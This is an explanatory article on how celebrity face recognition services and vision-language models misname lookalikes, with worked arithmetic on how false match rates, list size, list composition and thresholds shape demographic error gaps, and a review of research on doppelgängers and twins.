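# Lookalike Errors and Demographic Accuracy Gaps in Celebrity Face Recognition

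## How software names a famous face, and how it errs

Celebrity face recognition software identifies famous people in photographs and video. Broadcasters, streaming services and picture libraries use it to index archives that are slow and costly to label by hand. People want much the same service when they upload a picture to an AI assistant and ask who is in it. The software can give a celebrity's name to somebody else, or fail to give a celebrity the right name.

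Suppose a woman who is not a celebrity closely resembles a well-known film actor, and a friend gives a holiday photo of her to a program that names celebrities. The program should return no name. How it might arrive at the actor's name depends on its design, and two designs are now in use. One is a dedicated face recognition system with a fixed set of celebrities. The other is a vision-language model, an AI model that takes images and text as input and answers in text, as current AI assistants do.

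### Dedicated systems

The friend's picture is the probe photo, which shows the person to be identified. The celebrity list is the set of famous people a system can name, with reference images or learned associations for each. This list includes the actor but not the woman.

AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing arm, describes the usual steps in its public account of Rekognition face matching as of October 2024. The software locates the face in the image, crops the head and turns it upright. It converts the crop into a "face vector", a series of numbers representing the face, then compares this vector with a stored one and returns a similarity score from 0 to 100. A common way to compute such a score is cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between the two vectors (Neto, Sequeira and colleagues, *PIC-Score*, 2022). Engineers train the network so that photos of the same person produce vectors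 pointing in nearly the same direction and photos of different people do not.

Matching is hard because photos of the same person differ a great deal. Lighting, head pose, blur, glasses, expression and make-up all change the pixels, but a useful vector has to stay almost the same. AWS concedes that its software cannot be both very sensitive to small differences between people, such as identical twins, and very insensitive to changes such as make-up that enhances the cheekbones. A system that tolerates enough variation to recognise the actor with a new haircut and in bad light will also accept a stranger whose face differs from hers by no more than that. Such a stranger is a lookalike, an unrelated person whose face is unusually similar to another's.

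The system declares a match when the similarity score is above a threshold. In Amazon's general face matching, the customer sets this threshold. AWS gives 95 as an example for identity checks, where somebody may be trying to cheat, and 80 for media work, where photos of the same person vary more. A higher threshold rejects more lookalikes but also leaves more real celebrities unnamed.

The number of faces the software tries also matters. A comparison is a one-to-one test of whether two photos show the same person, as when a phone checks its owner's face. A search is a one-to-many test that compares a probe photo with everyone on a list. The software runs a search on the holiday photo, so the woman can match any celebrity on the list, including people her friend would never have thought of. AWS warns that a larger collection is more likely to contain two people who look alike.

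Not all celebrity products follow this recipe exactly. Google's image service searches for a match by comparing a detected face with an "indexed gallery of celebrities", according to Google Cloud's *Celebrity recognition*. Amazon told BuzzFeed News that its celebrity tool was a "classification" system and denied that it was face recognition. A classifier learns from many labelled photos which faces go with which name, then assigns one of those names to a new face. Amazon said the tool might identify the pirate Jack Sparrow as Johnny Depp, who plays him, with high confidence despite the make-up and costume, while its face recognition system would probably be less confident that the two matched. This is useful to a film archive but less reassuring for the woman in the holiday photo, because a system that identifies an actor despite a pirate's make-up may disregard other differences too.

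AWS's *Recognize celebrities in images and videos using Amazon Rekognition* shows a typical answer. For a photo of Werner Vogels, Amazon's chief technology officer, the software returns his name, an identifier, a Wikipedia link, the position of his face and a "MatchConfidence" of 99.88. A separate field lists the faces it found but could not name. The woman belongs in that field. If the software puts her there, it abstains, meaning it gives no name because the evidence is too weak.

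### Vision-language models

In a vision-language model, an image encoder turns the picture into vectors, and a language model uses them to write its answer a fragment at a time. There is no explicit list to search and no threshold for an operator to set. *Too Late to Recall* (Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues, 2025) reports that a representation of the particular thing in the picture forms inside the language model's layers, and the model then retrieves facts associated with it. In some older open models, the representation formed too late for the layers that normally supply such facts, and the answers were worse. If the representation formed from the woman's face is the actor's, the facts that follow will be the actor's too, and the friend may receive a filmography along with the wrong name.

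Models learn to associate names with faces from captioned images. In *Does CLIP Know My Face?*, Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2022) studied CLIP, a type of model from OpenAI that learns to match pictures with their captions and whose image encoder many later vision-language models reuse. They gave CLIP models photos of a person and a long list of possible names, then checked which name scored best. The models had learned to connect names with faces even for people who appeared rarely, in one experiment only 75 times each among 2.8 million image-text pairs.

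The people named in the captions are therefore the closest thing to a celebrity list. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) reports about 113,000 samples that mention celebrities in one web-scraped training set, covering 45,829 different names. Donald Trump's name appeared far more often than any other, and the most common occupations were actor, athlete, musician and politician. Nobody compiled this list, and it can't simply be read off the finished model.

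A model trained on captions also learns about things that surround a face. Hintersdorf and colleagues describe an earlier finding that a unit inside CLIP responds to pictures of Jesus Christ and also to crosses and crowns of thorns. Min, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Find the Clue, Not the Scene*, call such a distinctive detail an entity-recall clue. Keys beside a robed man, for instance, point to Saint Peter. The researchers took written reasoning that had ended in a wrong name, inserted a clue just before the first wrong guess, and let the model continue. This raised correct answers by 13.3 percentage points over inserting nothing, while a general description of the picture raised them by only 2.1. The figures show how much a name can depend on one detail, but they do not measure celebrity recognition, because the images also included landmarks and other subjects.

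A caption, a team shirt or an awards-night backdrop can serve as such a clue, and it can mislead. The software might be more likely to give the woman the actor's name if she is in front of a film-festival banner than if she is on an empty beach, even if her face looks the same in both photos. But when *VLM2-Bench* (2025) cropped photos to the face, to keep clothing and background from interfering, almost none of the models it tested became better at matching people.

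Models also have trouble with unfamiliar faces. In *VLMs Need Words*, Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked models to pick out, from four faces, the one that belonged to the same person as a reference face. One mid-sized model was right 84% of the time with celebrities it could name and 66% of the time with artificial faces that had no name, although its internal vectors held enough information to do better on both. *VLMs Need Words* concludes that these models turn a face into a name where they can, then work with the name. Without a name, they fall back on verbal descriptions, which are often partly invented. The models have no name for the woman's face, and a loose, partly invented description of it can fit an actor just as well.

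### Names for the errors

A false match occurs when software declares two different people to be the same person. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that end in a false match. The wrong-name rate is the share of people not on the celebrity list who receive a name from it. Because one search involves many comparisons, the wrong-name rate can be much larger than a very small false match rate. Only the wrong-name rate applies to vision-language models, because they make no explicit comparisons.

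A miss occurs when the software does not recognise a real celebrity and either leaves the person unnamed or gives another name. If it gives another celebrity's name, the error is a celebrity mix-up, which counts as both a miss and a wrong name.

| Person in the probe photo | Name returned | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The private woman | None | Correct; the system abstains |
| The private woman | The actor's | Wrong name |
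| The actor | The actor's | Correct |
| The actor | None | Miss |
| The actor | Another celebrity's | Celebrity mix-up |

A demographic gap is a difference in any of these error rates between groups defined by race, sex, age or nationality. Any claim about a gap needs to specify which error it concerns, because a system could miss celebrities from one group more often while giving wrong names mostly to private people from another.

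### Scores, confidence and probability

If the program returns the actor's name with a 99 beside it, the friend will probably read this as a 99% chance of being right. A similarity score does not mean that. It measures resemblance, and a lookalike has plenty of resemblance. To get from the score to a probability one needs to know how often such a score turns up when the two photos show one person, how often it turns up when they show two, and how common each situation was to begin with. Neto and colleagues combine these with Bayes' rule:

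P(same person | s) = g(s) · p / [g(s) · p + f(s) · (1 − p)]

Here s is the score, g(s) is how common that score is among pairs of photos of the same person, f(s) is how common it is among pairs of photos of different people, and p is the share of same-person pairs before anyone looks at the score.

The reliability of a match depends heavily on p, the share of pairs that show the same person. As an invented example, suppose a score of 99 is a thousand times as common among same-person pairs as among different-person pairs. A match at 99 is then right about 99.9% of the time if half of all pairs show the same person, but only about half the time if one pair in a thousand does. Neto and colleagues set p at one half for simplicity and note that an operator can replace it with a figure that suits the application.

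This makes vendors' advice on where to use their products easier to understand. AWS describes its celebrity recognition as only for cases where one expects to find a known celebrity in a produced image or video, and Google restricts its own to professionally photographed media. Because p is high in a photo from a premiere but close to zero in a holiday album, a score that is good evidence in the premiere photo may be poor evidence in the album.

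The labels companies give their scores do not make them easier to interpret. AWS's *Amazon Rekognition FAQs* defines the confidence score for objects and scenes as "the probability that a given prediction is correct". Elsewhere, AWS describes face similarity as a measure of "how likely" two faces are to be the same person, then adds that even 99% does not guarantee a match. In the Vogels example, the match score appears next to a "Confidence" of 99.99 for the detected face. That second number measures only whether the box contains a face, not whose face it is.

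A sample answer in Microsoft's *Domain-specific content detection* names the company's chief executive, Satya Nadella, with a "confidence" of 0.99999857. There is reason to hesitate before reading a classifier's score as a probability, which here would mean roughly one wrong name in 700,000 such answers. CLIP, for example, scores the photo against each name on a list and then rescales the scores so that they add up to one. If the right name is not on the list, as the private woman's never is, the scores still add up to one, and some wrong name gets the largest share.

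A vision-language model may name a face in a fluent sentence without giving any score, and the sentence reads just as smoothly when the name is wrong. Asking the model how sure it is only produces more text. In *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) had two small models rate their confidence from 0 to 10. Confidence fell slightly as the researchers hid more of a model's own reasoning from it, then rose again once they had hidden all of it. Phrases such as "let me recheck" did not consistently lower confidence. One model corrected itself repeatedly, reached a wrong answer and rated its confidence 9 out of 10. These experiments mainly used mathematical problems with pictures, so the exact results may not hold for faces or much larger models. They are still a good reason not to treat a stated "90% sure" as a measured error rate.

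### Products since 2017

In 2017 the start-up Clarifai demonstrated software that could match faces to a list of 10,000 celebrities. MIT Technology Review's *AI That's Into Celebrity Spotting* describes how it handled a photo from a press event for the film *Hidden Figures*. The software correctly named Janelle Monáe, Octavia Spencer, Taraji P. Henson and Pharrell Williams. A poster behind them showed Katherine Johnson and Mary Jackson, two of the real women the film portrays, and the software identified them as Whoopi Goldberg and the male comedian Chevy Chase. Both guesses had low confidence, so a sensible threshold would have suppressed them. The software confused one celebrity with another only if Johnson and Jackson were on Clarifai's list; otherwise, it gave celebrity names to people outside the list.

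By October 2019 Microsoft and Amazon were also selling celebrity recognition, and *Saving Face* (Raji, Gebru and colleagues, 2020) tested their services along with Clarifai's. Clarifai let users see the full list of celebrities its service could name. Amazon did not disclose its list, and the researchers had to estimate Microsoft's from a public dataset of 100,000 names. Google began offering celebrity recognition at the end of October 2019. *Celebrity Recognition now available to approved media & entertainment customers* (Barnes and Schwartz, 2019) described Google's predefined list of thousands of actors and athletes, which was built from licensed images. Customers could not add anyone to it.

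These services exist mainly to make archives searchable. A news channel may need every clip of a politician within minutes, or a sports broadcaster may want one player's best moments. AWS's *Celebrity recognition compared to face search* states that Amazon's list currently covers "well over a hundred thousand" people. It describes the tool as a way to narrow a large archive to a small set of likely images, which human operators should then check if accuracy matters.

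Google shut down celebrity recognition in its Video Intelligence API in September 2025 and withdrew support for the whole service a year later, according to Google Cloud's *Video Intelligence API Deprecations*. Google recommends that remaining customers move to Gemini, its family of vision-language models, which have no predefined list of licensed faces.

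## What error rates imply when a face is searched against thousands

When the friend gives the holiday photo to a dedicated system, the system compares the face with many others, and each comparison could produce a wrong name. The number of wrong names depends on the list and the photos as much as on the software.

### From one comparison to a whole list

Let f be the false match rate between different people in the woman's own group, for example women of her race, and let N be the number of people from that group on the list. The chance that she does not match one particular celebrity is 1 − f. If each comparison is independent of the others, the chance that she matches none of them is 1 − f multiplied by itself N times. In all other cases she gets a famous name:

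wrong-name rate = 1 − (1 − f)^N

Suppose the list has 10,000 names, all from her group. If f is one in a million, about 1% of strangers get a famous name. If f is one in 100,000, about 9.5% do. While N × f is well below one, the wrong-name rate is close to N × f, so doubling the list nearly doubles the rate. As N × f grows, the rate rises more slowly because it cannot pass 100%. With 100,000 names and an f of one in 100,000, the rate is 63%.

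The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests face recognition algorithms, sets out the same formula for face searches in general in *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates*. In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) use it to calculate that f has to be about one in 100 million to hold false alarms to one search in 100 on a list of a million people. Access control systems typically aim for an f between one in 100,000 and one in 1,000. That may be adequate for a door, where the system only checks whether a visitor is the employee they claim to be. In a search against 10,000 celebrities, the strictest of those settings would still give 9.5% of strangers a wrong name, and the loosest would give one to nearly all of them.

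One-to-one accuracy is thus a poor guide to how a search will perform. *Biometric Performance as a Function of Gallery Size* (2019) describes experiments in which a list grew from 1,000 to 10,000 people. The equal error rate, a common summary of one-to-one accuracy, hardly moved, but the share of listed people whom the software ranked first changed. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues, 2026) reviews several studies of list size. In one, by Pangelinan and colleagues, adding people to the list raised the scores of the best wrong matches and left the scores of right matches largely unchanged.

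The formula ignores matches between groups, and there is some justification for that. Howard, Sirotin and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying the Extent to Which Race and Gender Features Determine Identity*, ran photos of 333 volunteers through five commercial algorithms. All five gave higher similarity scores to strangers who shared a sex and race than to strangers who did not. An iris recognition algorithm showed no such effect. *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* (2025) likewise describes top matches from another demographic group as rare when the person searched is not on the list. But rare matches can add up over a long list, and NIST warns that they are "not insignificant", with male–female false matches among people aged 12 to 20 as an example. Its fuller version of the formula has a term for each group on the list. While the rates are small, this reduces to a sum:

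wrong-name rate ≈ n₁f₁ + n₂f₂ + n₃f₃ + …

Here n₁ is the number of listed people from group 1, f₁ is the rate at which faces from the woman's group falsely match faces from group 1, and so on for the other groups.

The result also depends on how testers measured f. Many tests pair strangers at random, so most pairs differ in age, sex or race and are easy to tell apart. Grother and colleagues call this practice inappropriate for face recognition because it underestimates the false match rates that occur in use. They cite an earlier experiment in which pairing strangers of the same age, sex and race produced false match rates a hundred times higher than random pairing. Suppose a vendor measures a rate of one in a million on random pairs, but the rate among women of the same age and race is one in 10,000. If 500 of the 10,000 names on the list belong to such women, a private woman of that age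 and race has a 5% chance of getting one of their names. Multiplying the vendor's rate by 10,000 would give 1%.

According to NIST, most search algorithms compare the face separately with each one on the list, but a significant minority do not, and the formula fails for those. Some adjust the highest scores among different people so that the wrong-name rate stays about the same however long the list is. Only test searches can establish error rates for this minority of algorithms, or for classifiers and vision-language models.

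Even when software does make separate comparisons, N may be smaller than the number of comparisons. If a celebrity has ten reference photos, the software may make ten comparisons for one name. These comparisons are far from independent because all ten photos show the same face, but a stranger who doesn't match nine of the photos may still match the tenth.

### How many of the names are right

The wrong-name rate is the share of photos of unlisted people that the system labels with a celebrity's name. A picture editor also needs to know how often the names the system gives are right, which depends in part on what share of the photos show listed celebrities.

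Suppose software compares an archive of 100,000 photos, each showing one person, against a list of 10,000 celebrities. One percent of the photos show a celebrity on the list, and the software recognises 97% of those celebrities. For simplicity, everybody belongs to the same demographic group.

| | f = one in a million | f = one in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Photos of listed celebrities | 1,000 | 1,000 |
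| Right names | 970 | 970 |
| Photos of other people | 99,000 | 99,000 |
| Wrong names | about 985 | about 9,420 |
| Share of all names that are right | about 50% | about 9% |

Although the software recognises 97% of the celebrities, at best half of the names it gives are right. At the higher false match rate, it would give ten wrong names for every right one. The table leaves out cases where the software mistakes one celebrity for another, which could add at most 30 wrong names, one for each celebrity it failed to recognise.

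Now suppose the same software, with the same list, processes 100,000 photos from film premieres, and 90% of them show listed celebrities. It correctly names the celebrity in 87,300 photos. It also gives wrong names to about 100 strangers if the false match rate is one in a million, or about 950 if the rate is one in 100,000. At the lower rate, 99.9% of the names it gives are right, and at the higher rate, 98.9% are.

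Security systems differ in the same way. Grother and colleagues contrast boarding a cruise ship, where almost everybody in the queue is on the list, with spotting "high rollers" in a casino, where few patrons are. They also mention a football club that checked about 21,000 spectators against a watchlist of about 50 people. At one false match per million comparisons, a list that short would produce about one wrong alert per game. If the club searched the same crowd against 10,000 celebrities, it would get about 200 wrong names.

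Researchers can calculate the share of a system's names that are right from its wrong-name rate, the share of celebrities it recognises, and the share of photos that show celebrities. This works for any system, including a vision-language model, and does not require separate comparisons. But for a vision-language model, researchers have to measure the wrong-name rate on photos of people who are not famous.

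### Who is on the list

N counts only the listed people from a person's own group, so the make-up of the list can reduce, cancel or reverse a demographic gap in the false match rate. Suppose the software has a false match rate of one in a million within group A and one in 100,000 within group B, which is ten times higher. The list includes 7,400 people from group A and 500 from group B. The wrong-name rate is then 0.74% for private people from group A and 0.50% for those from group B. Group B's rate is slightly lower because the list has so few celebrities for its members to resemble.

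Group B's advantage disappears once the list has more than 740 people from that group, a tenth of group A's number. It also depends on ignoring false matches between the groups, which raise group B's rate more because most of the list is from group A. If members of the two groups falsely match each other once in ten million comparisons, the wrong-name rates become about 0.75% for group A and 0.57% for group B. If these matches are more common than about one in three million, group B has the higher rate.

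Drozdowski, Rathgeb and Busch (2021), in *Demographic Fairness in Face Identification*, found the same kind of reversal with real faces and called it the "watchlist imbalance effect". They ran ArcFace, an open-source face recognition model, on police-style photos of about 13,000 people. The false match rate among women was almost four times the rate among men, and the rate between men and women was about a tenth of the rate between people of the same sex. When the list had equal numbers of men and women, unlisted women were wrongly matched to someone on it more often than unlisted men. When men made up 75% of the list, the two rates were nearly identical, and at 90% men had the higher rate. When the list was mostly women, the gap between women's and men's rates was wider than with an equal list.

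The formula somewhat overestimated wrong-name rates in these experiments, but it predicted the relative gap between the sexes very closely. It is therefore more useful for judging which group a list puts at greater risk than for forecasting the exact number of errors. The experiments covered only one model, one set of photos and two groups, so they are weak evidence that the formula applies to every celebrity service.

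For celebrities, composition works in the opposite direction. The software can only recognise people who are on the list, so a celebrity's chance of being recognised is:

chance of recognition = coverage of the list × hit rate

Coverage is the share of a group's famous people who are on the list, and the hit rate is the share of listed people the software recognises. Suppose the list covers 80% of famous people from group A and 30% from group B, and the hit rate is 97% for both. The software would then recognise 78% of group A's celebrities and 29% of group B's. Perfect matching would raise group B's figure only to 30%.

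So the short list that protects private people from group B also leaves most of the group's celebrities unnamed. If the vendor raises group B's coverage to 80% as well, the number of group B celebrities on the list grows from 500 to about 1,330. Misses fall sharply, but the wrong-name rate for private people from group B rises from 0.50% to 1.3%, well above group A's. A vendor can avoid this tradeoff only by improving the matching. Audits of real products have measured how uneven their celebrity lists are.

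An audit that reports a single gap could therefore find it in either direction, depending on whether its photos show celebrities or private people. *A Deep Dive into Dataset Imbalance and Bias in Face Identification* (2022) reports that imbalances in the number of men and women in a dataset, the number of photos of each person, and the make-up of the list being searched each affect the gender gap differently. Auditors have to control for all of them before they attribute a gap to the software.

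Error rates also differ from error counts, because the number of false matches in a group rises with the number of searches of its members, as NIST points out. If an archive has 90,000 photos of private people from group A and 9,000 from group B, rates of 0.74% and 0.50% produce about 660 wrong names in group A and 45 in group B. A journalist who collected examples would find mostly people from group A, even if group B's rate were several times higher.

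### One threshold for everyone

The false match rate depends on the software and the threshold it uses. Grother and colleagues note that the vast majority of biometric systems apply one fixed threshold to all comparisons. If photos of two different people tend to get higher similarity scores in one group than in another, that group will have a higher false match rate.

A small difference in scores between groups can cause a large difference in false matches. Suppose the similarity scores for pairs of different people follow a bell curve, and the operator sets a threshold that one pair in a million passes in group A. If group B's curve has the same shape but sits half a standard deviation higher, about one pair in 100,000 passes the same threshold. This small shift multiplies false matches by ten because they come entirely from the far end of the curve. Real scores don't follow a bell curve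 exactly, especially at the extremes, so the tenfold figure is only an illustration.

If the operator raised the threshold by half a standard deviation, group B's false match rate would fall to one in a million and group A's to about one in 13 million. The gap between the groups would narrow in absolute terms, from nine false matches per million comparisons to less than one, but widen in relative terms, with group B's rate going from ten times group A's to almost 13 times.

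In *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs*, Öztürk, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2026) asked small vision-language models to score pairs of faces from 0 to 100, then applied thresholds to the scores themselves. At stricter thresholds, the relative inequality between groups grew, even where the absolute differences stayed small. The ratio between groups' false match rates often became meaningless because some group's rate had fallen close to zero. Such a ratio is hard to interpret without the rates themselves.

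A higher threshold also removes some correct names. Suppose that, in the archive where 1% of the photos show celebrities, the operator raises the threshold enough to reduce f from one in 100,000 to one in a million, and the share of celebrities recognised falls from 97% to 90%. The archive loses 70 correct names and more than 8,400 wrong ones, which most people would accept. With the premiere photos, the same change removes 6,300 correct names and about 850 wrong ones. An operator who mainly wants a searchable archive might well refuse to make it, and the few strangers on the red carpet would continue to be misnamed.

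Grother and colleagues give an example of how the trade-off between false matches and misses affects different groups. An operator aims for one false match in 5,000 and later finds that one group has five times that rate. Raising the threshold solves the problem for that group, but it increases misses in every group, including those whose false match rate was already acceptable.

Grother and colleagues consider avoiding this in identity checks by setting a separate threshold for each group, but they discount the idea. The operator would have to work out the right thresholds by testing and record everyone's group, and an impostor could look for a stolen passport from a country with a lenient threshold. In celebrity recognition, the woman in the holiday photo has not shown a passport, so the software would have to guess her race and sex from her face before choosing a threshold for comparing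 her with the actor. If it guessed wrong, it would apply the wrong threshold.

Separate thresholds can also distort research. *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2026) reports that the international standard for measuring demographic gaps, ISO/IEC 19795-10, recommends one threshold for all groups. Choosing the best threshold for each group makes a system look fairer than it would be in use. Grother and colleagues criticise an older practice of reporting each group's misses at the same false match rate. This also gives each group its own threshold, and it hides any gap in false matches.

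### Why an average hides the lookalike

When software searches for 100 strangers in a list of 10,000 celebrities, it makes a million comparisons. At a false match rate of one in a million, it will make one false match on average, which is a wrong-name rate of 1%. If the software processes new photos of the same 100 people, it might misidentify a different stranger each time, or it might always misidentify the one who looks like a celebrity.

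Suppose a system returns a wrong name for 1% of photos, and each person uploads 20. If the errors are random, about 18% of people get a wrong name at least once, and hardly anybody gets one repeatedly. If the errors all come from lookalikes, 1% of people could get a wrong name on all 20 photos while the other 99% never get one. An audit with one photo per person would report a wrong-name rate of 1% in both cases.

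Real systems fall between these extremes, since a change in lighting or pose can push a score across the threshold. But errors are likely to concentrate on particular people. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* attributes false matches mainly to anatomical similarity and notes that they occur even in pristine photos. A lookalike's anatomy stays much the same from one photo to the next, so a sharper picture will not necessarily help.

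*How Unique Is a Face* (2021) describes Doddington's zoo, a scheme in which biometrics researchers give people animal names based on the errors they attract. Sheep are easy to recognise and goats are difficult. Lambs are easy to imitate, and wolves easily imitate others. In celebrity recognition, a goat is a star whom the software repeatedly misses, a lamb is a star whose name it gives to many strangers, and a wolf is a private person whose face matches many stars.

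Wolves may help explain why the formula gave Drozdowski and colleagues rates that were too high. At a false match rate of one in 100,000, the million comparisons for 100 strangers produce ten false matches. If these are spread at random, between nine and ten strangers get a wrong name on average, but if a single wolf accounts for all ten, only one does. Concentrating false matches in a few people therefore lowers the wrong-name rate for the group, but makes those people far more likely to get a wrong name.

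*The Biometric Menagerie* (2012) found that, in iris recognition, the boundaries between these categories were unstable and shifted with the system's settings as well as with the people. Similarly, in face recognition, a woman whom one program always identifies as the actor may get no name from another program, or from the same one after an update. Whether her resemblance to the actor causes an error depends on which features the software weighs and where the threshold is.

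In the NIST tests that Grother and colleagues describe, identical twins always produced false matches at any practical threshold. When the threshold was set high enough to limit false alarms to one search in 10,000, one 2019 algorithm searching lists of a million or more police photos missed half of the listed people. Grother and colleagues ruled out mislabelled photos as the main cause and pointed to twins and to siblings, whose faces are also unusually similar.

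Several reference photos of each celebrity may help where the score alone does not. Every search has a top match, even when the person is not on the list, so *Are You In or Out (of gallery)?* checks where the top-ranked person's other photos rank. They should rank close behind if the probe photo shows that person, and much lower if the match comes from an incidental feature of one photo. In the experiments, high ranks for the other photos were a good sign that the person was on the list. The method seems best suited to catching chance resemblances between two pictures. A celebrity's twin, or someone who looks like the celebrity from every angle, could still match all of the celebrity's photos.

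## Experiments with lookalikes, on machines and on people

Average error rates are a poor measure of how face recognition software handles lookalikes, so several research groups have collected pairs of similar faces to test it. Some have also shown such pairs to people, because a person often makes the final check on a name the software proposes.

### Celebrities and their doubles

Lamba, Sarkar and colleagues (2011), in *Can Humans and Automatic Algorithms Recognize Look-Alike Faces?*, built an early collection, the Look-Alike Face database, from websites that pair celebrities with people who resemble them. It contains five photos of each of 50 well-known people and five lookalike photos for each. They first trained and tested algorithms of the time on photos of 600 other people. One of the better ones recognised 79% of same-person pairs at a false match rate of 0.1%. On the celebrities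 and their lookalikes, the same kinds of algorithm had equal error rates (the error rate at the threshold where false matches and misses are equally common) above 50%, which is no better than chance. None of them used the neural networks that face recognition now depends on.

Disguised Faces in the Wild, a larger set made up mostly of celebrity photos, includes impersonators. *Recognizing Disguised Faces in the Wild* (2018) reports how the entrants in a competition handled them. In the impersonation test, the system MiRA-Face recognised 95% of the genuine pairs when the threshold accepted 1% of the false pairs, but only 51% when it accepted 0.1%. Disguises caused less trouble at the stricter threshold. In the test with people who had disguised themselves, the share of genuine pairs that one model recognised fell only from 91% to 79%.

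The most useful measurements come from the HDA Doppelgänger database, introduced in *Impact of Doppelgängers on Face Recognition* (Rathgeb, Drozdowski and colleagues, 2021). It contains 400 lookalike pairs, mostly of celebrities, which the researchers found by searching the web for words such as "lookalikes", then checked by hand. In *Reliable Detection of Doppelgängers based on Deep Face Representations* (2022), Rathgeb, Fischer and colleagues ran these pairs and the impersonators from Disguised Faces in the Wild through a commercial system. They set its thresholds on random pairs of strangers, then counted how many lookalike pairs it accepted as the same person.

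| False match rate for random strangers | False match rate for HDA lookalikes | False match rate for impersonators |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 52.4% | 39.7% |
| 0.1% | 29.8% | 17.1% |
| 0.01% | 17.2% | 6.9% |

A stricter threshold helps much less with lookalikes than with strangers. From the top row to the bottom, false matches between random strangers fall a hundredfold, but those between HDA lookalikes fall only threefold. At the strictest threshold, a lookalike pair is about 1,700 times as likely to match as a random pair. A search against 10,000 celebrities would need a stricter threshold than any Rathgeb and colleagues tested, so 17% probably overstates how often a well-configured celebrity service would falsely match lookalikes.

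At that setting, the software distinguished most of the doubles, however alike they looked to the people who posted them online. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average similarity score was 0.92 for photos of the same person, 0.05 for random strangers and 0.34 for HDA lookalikes. But the highest lookalike score was 0.96, above the average for photos of the same person, and no usable threshold would reject a pair like that. This fits the pattern in which a few people are repeatedly misidentified while most never are.

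People and face recognition software differ somewhat in which faces they treat as similar. Sami, Soleymani and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Human Face Similarity Using Identical Twins*, built a separate network to measure resemblance and compared its output with the scores of a face recognition tool. They concluded that resemblance contributes to the score but may not be the main factor. Rathgeb and colleagues warn that a deep network can give a high score to two faces that look different to a person. Collections of celebrity doubles will miss such cases, in which the software might match someone to an actor to whom nobody has ever compared them.

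We can learn little about demographic gaps from these collections. The HDA pairs are half male and half female and include various ages and skin colours, but Rathgeb and colleagues report a single error rate for all the pairs.

### Strangers as alike as twins

The Canadian photographer François Brunelle has spent more than two decades finding unrelated people who look alike. Joshi and colleagues (2022) studied 32 of the pairs. According to Jordan's *Sous le capot des sosies* (2024), they ran the portraits through three face recognition systems, one of them Microsoft's. All three systems matched 16 pairs, and at least two matched 25. The 16 pairs had similarity scores close to those of identical twins. That closeness has limited significance, since Joshi and colleagues had kept only the pairs that every system matched.

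The participants also gave saliva for DNA analysis, which ruled out even distant kinship within the pairs. In nine of the 16 pairs, the two people carried the same variants at nearly 20,000 places in their DNA, across 3,730 genes. About a quarter of those genes were already known to affect face shape. The rest of the genome differed as it would between any two strangers. Jordan's explanation is that among more than eight billion people, even very improbable coincidences will happen. Medical Xpress' *People with similar faces likely have similar DNA* (2022) lists the study's limits: a small sample, black-and-white pictures and mostly European participants. The study therefore can't show whether some populations have more lookalikes than others.

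Identical twins are the extreme case. In 2022, NIST tested face recognition algorithms on them, using thresholds that wrongly matched one in 10,000 pairs of unrelated people. *Revisiting Face Recognition for Monozygotic Twins* (Zang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that most algorithms at that setting accepted one twin as the other 98% to 99% of the time, and the best algorithm did so 47.5% of the time.

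Zang and colleagues then built the Celeb Twins Test Set from web photos of 80 sets of famous twins, with 12 photos of each person. Half of its 21,120 photo pairs show the same person twice, and the other half show both twins. Twelve current open-source matchers classified between 73% and 77% of the pairs correctly, where guessing would give 50%. The same matchers scored at least 97% on the field's standard tests.

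An accuracy of about 75% is compatible with NIST's 99% false match rate because the two tests set their thresholds differently. Zang and colleagues chose the threshold that worked best on other twins, while NIST chose one that suits unrelated people. A celebrity service that uses one threshold for everybody is closer to NIST's test. If its list has only one of two famous twins, it will probably give that twin's name to both.

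Accuracy also varied widely between sets of twins. The matcher that Zang and colleagues examined most closely was at least 90% accurate on 17 sets but below 60% on seven. The twins it separated well mostly had clear, frontal photos. The twins it separated poorly were more likely to wear caps, turn their heads or have hair over their foreheads.

More than half of the twins have a mole or another skin mark that distinguishes them. To find out whether the software uses such marks, Zang and colleagues edited photos of the actor Tamera Mowry to remove the mark below her left eye. The software distinguished the edited photos from those of her twin, Tia, as easily as it had the originals. It also treated each original and its edited copy as almost identical. The results were the same for two other sets of twins.

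Zang and colleagues suggest several reasons. Twins are probably far less than 1% of the people in training data, so a network gains little by learning to separate them. Engineers also commonly flip training photos left to right at random, so a mole appears on each cheek half the time. Retraining one matcher without the flips raised its accuracy only to 78.6%, not a significant improvement. Finally, the matchers shrink each face to 112 by 112 pixels, which can make a mole hard to see. Zang and colleagues cite a different kind of program that looks for skin marks directly and did better, reaching 96% on selected photos of 74 sets of twins.

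### How many people have a famous lookalike

Tests on chosen pairs show how a system handles hard cases, but not how often those cases will come up in use, because the researchers decided how many to include. The 17% in the HDA test is the chance of a false match for a pair already selected as lookalikes, not the share of strangers who would be misidentified as a celebrity.

Calculating how much a false match rate for lookalikes adds to the overall wrong-name rate requires knowing how many people closely resemble somebody on the list. If one private person in 1,000 resembles a listed celebrity as closely as the people in the HDA pairs resemble each other, a 17% false match rate would add about 0.02 percentage points to the wrong-name rate. If one in 20 does, it would add about 0.9 points. Both proportions are invented, and the experiments described here do not provide real ones for any celebrity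 service.

Estimates of how common lookalikes are differ. Sami and colleagues describe a 2005 study in which, at a false match rate of 0.1%, 92% of the people in one dataset had at least one false match with somebody else in it, but almost nobody in another dataset did. The study acknowledged that its software might have exaggerated the number of lookalikes. Sami and colleagues searched large face datasets with their own measure of resemblance and concluded that lookalike pairs were quite rare.

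The doubles who appear on websites are also a biased sample. People notice a resemblance to somebody very famous, and they may play it up. Rathgeb and colleagues observe that doubles usually copy details such as hairstyle and accessories. Someone who resembles a minor television actor from another country may never find out, although the actor could well be on a list of 100,000 names.

### A detector for lookalikes

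Besides measuring the problem, Rathgeb and colleagues built a detector that compares two photos and classifies them as showing one person or two lookalikes.

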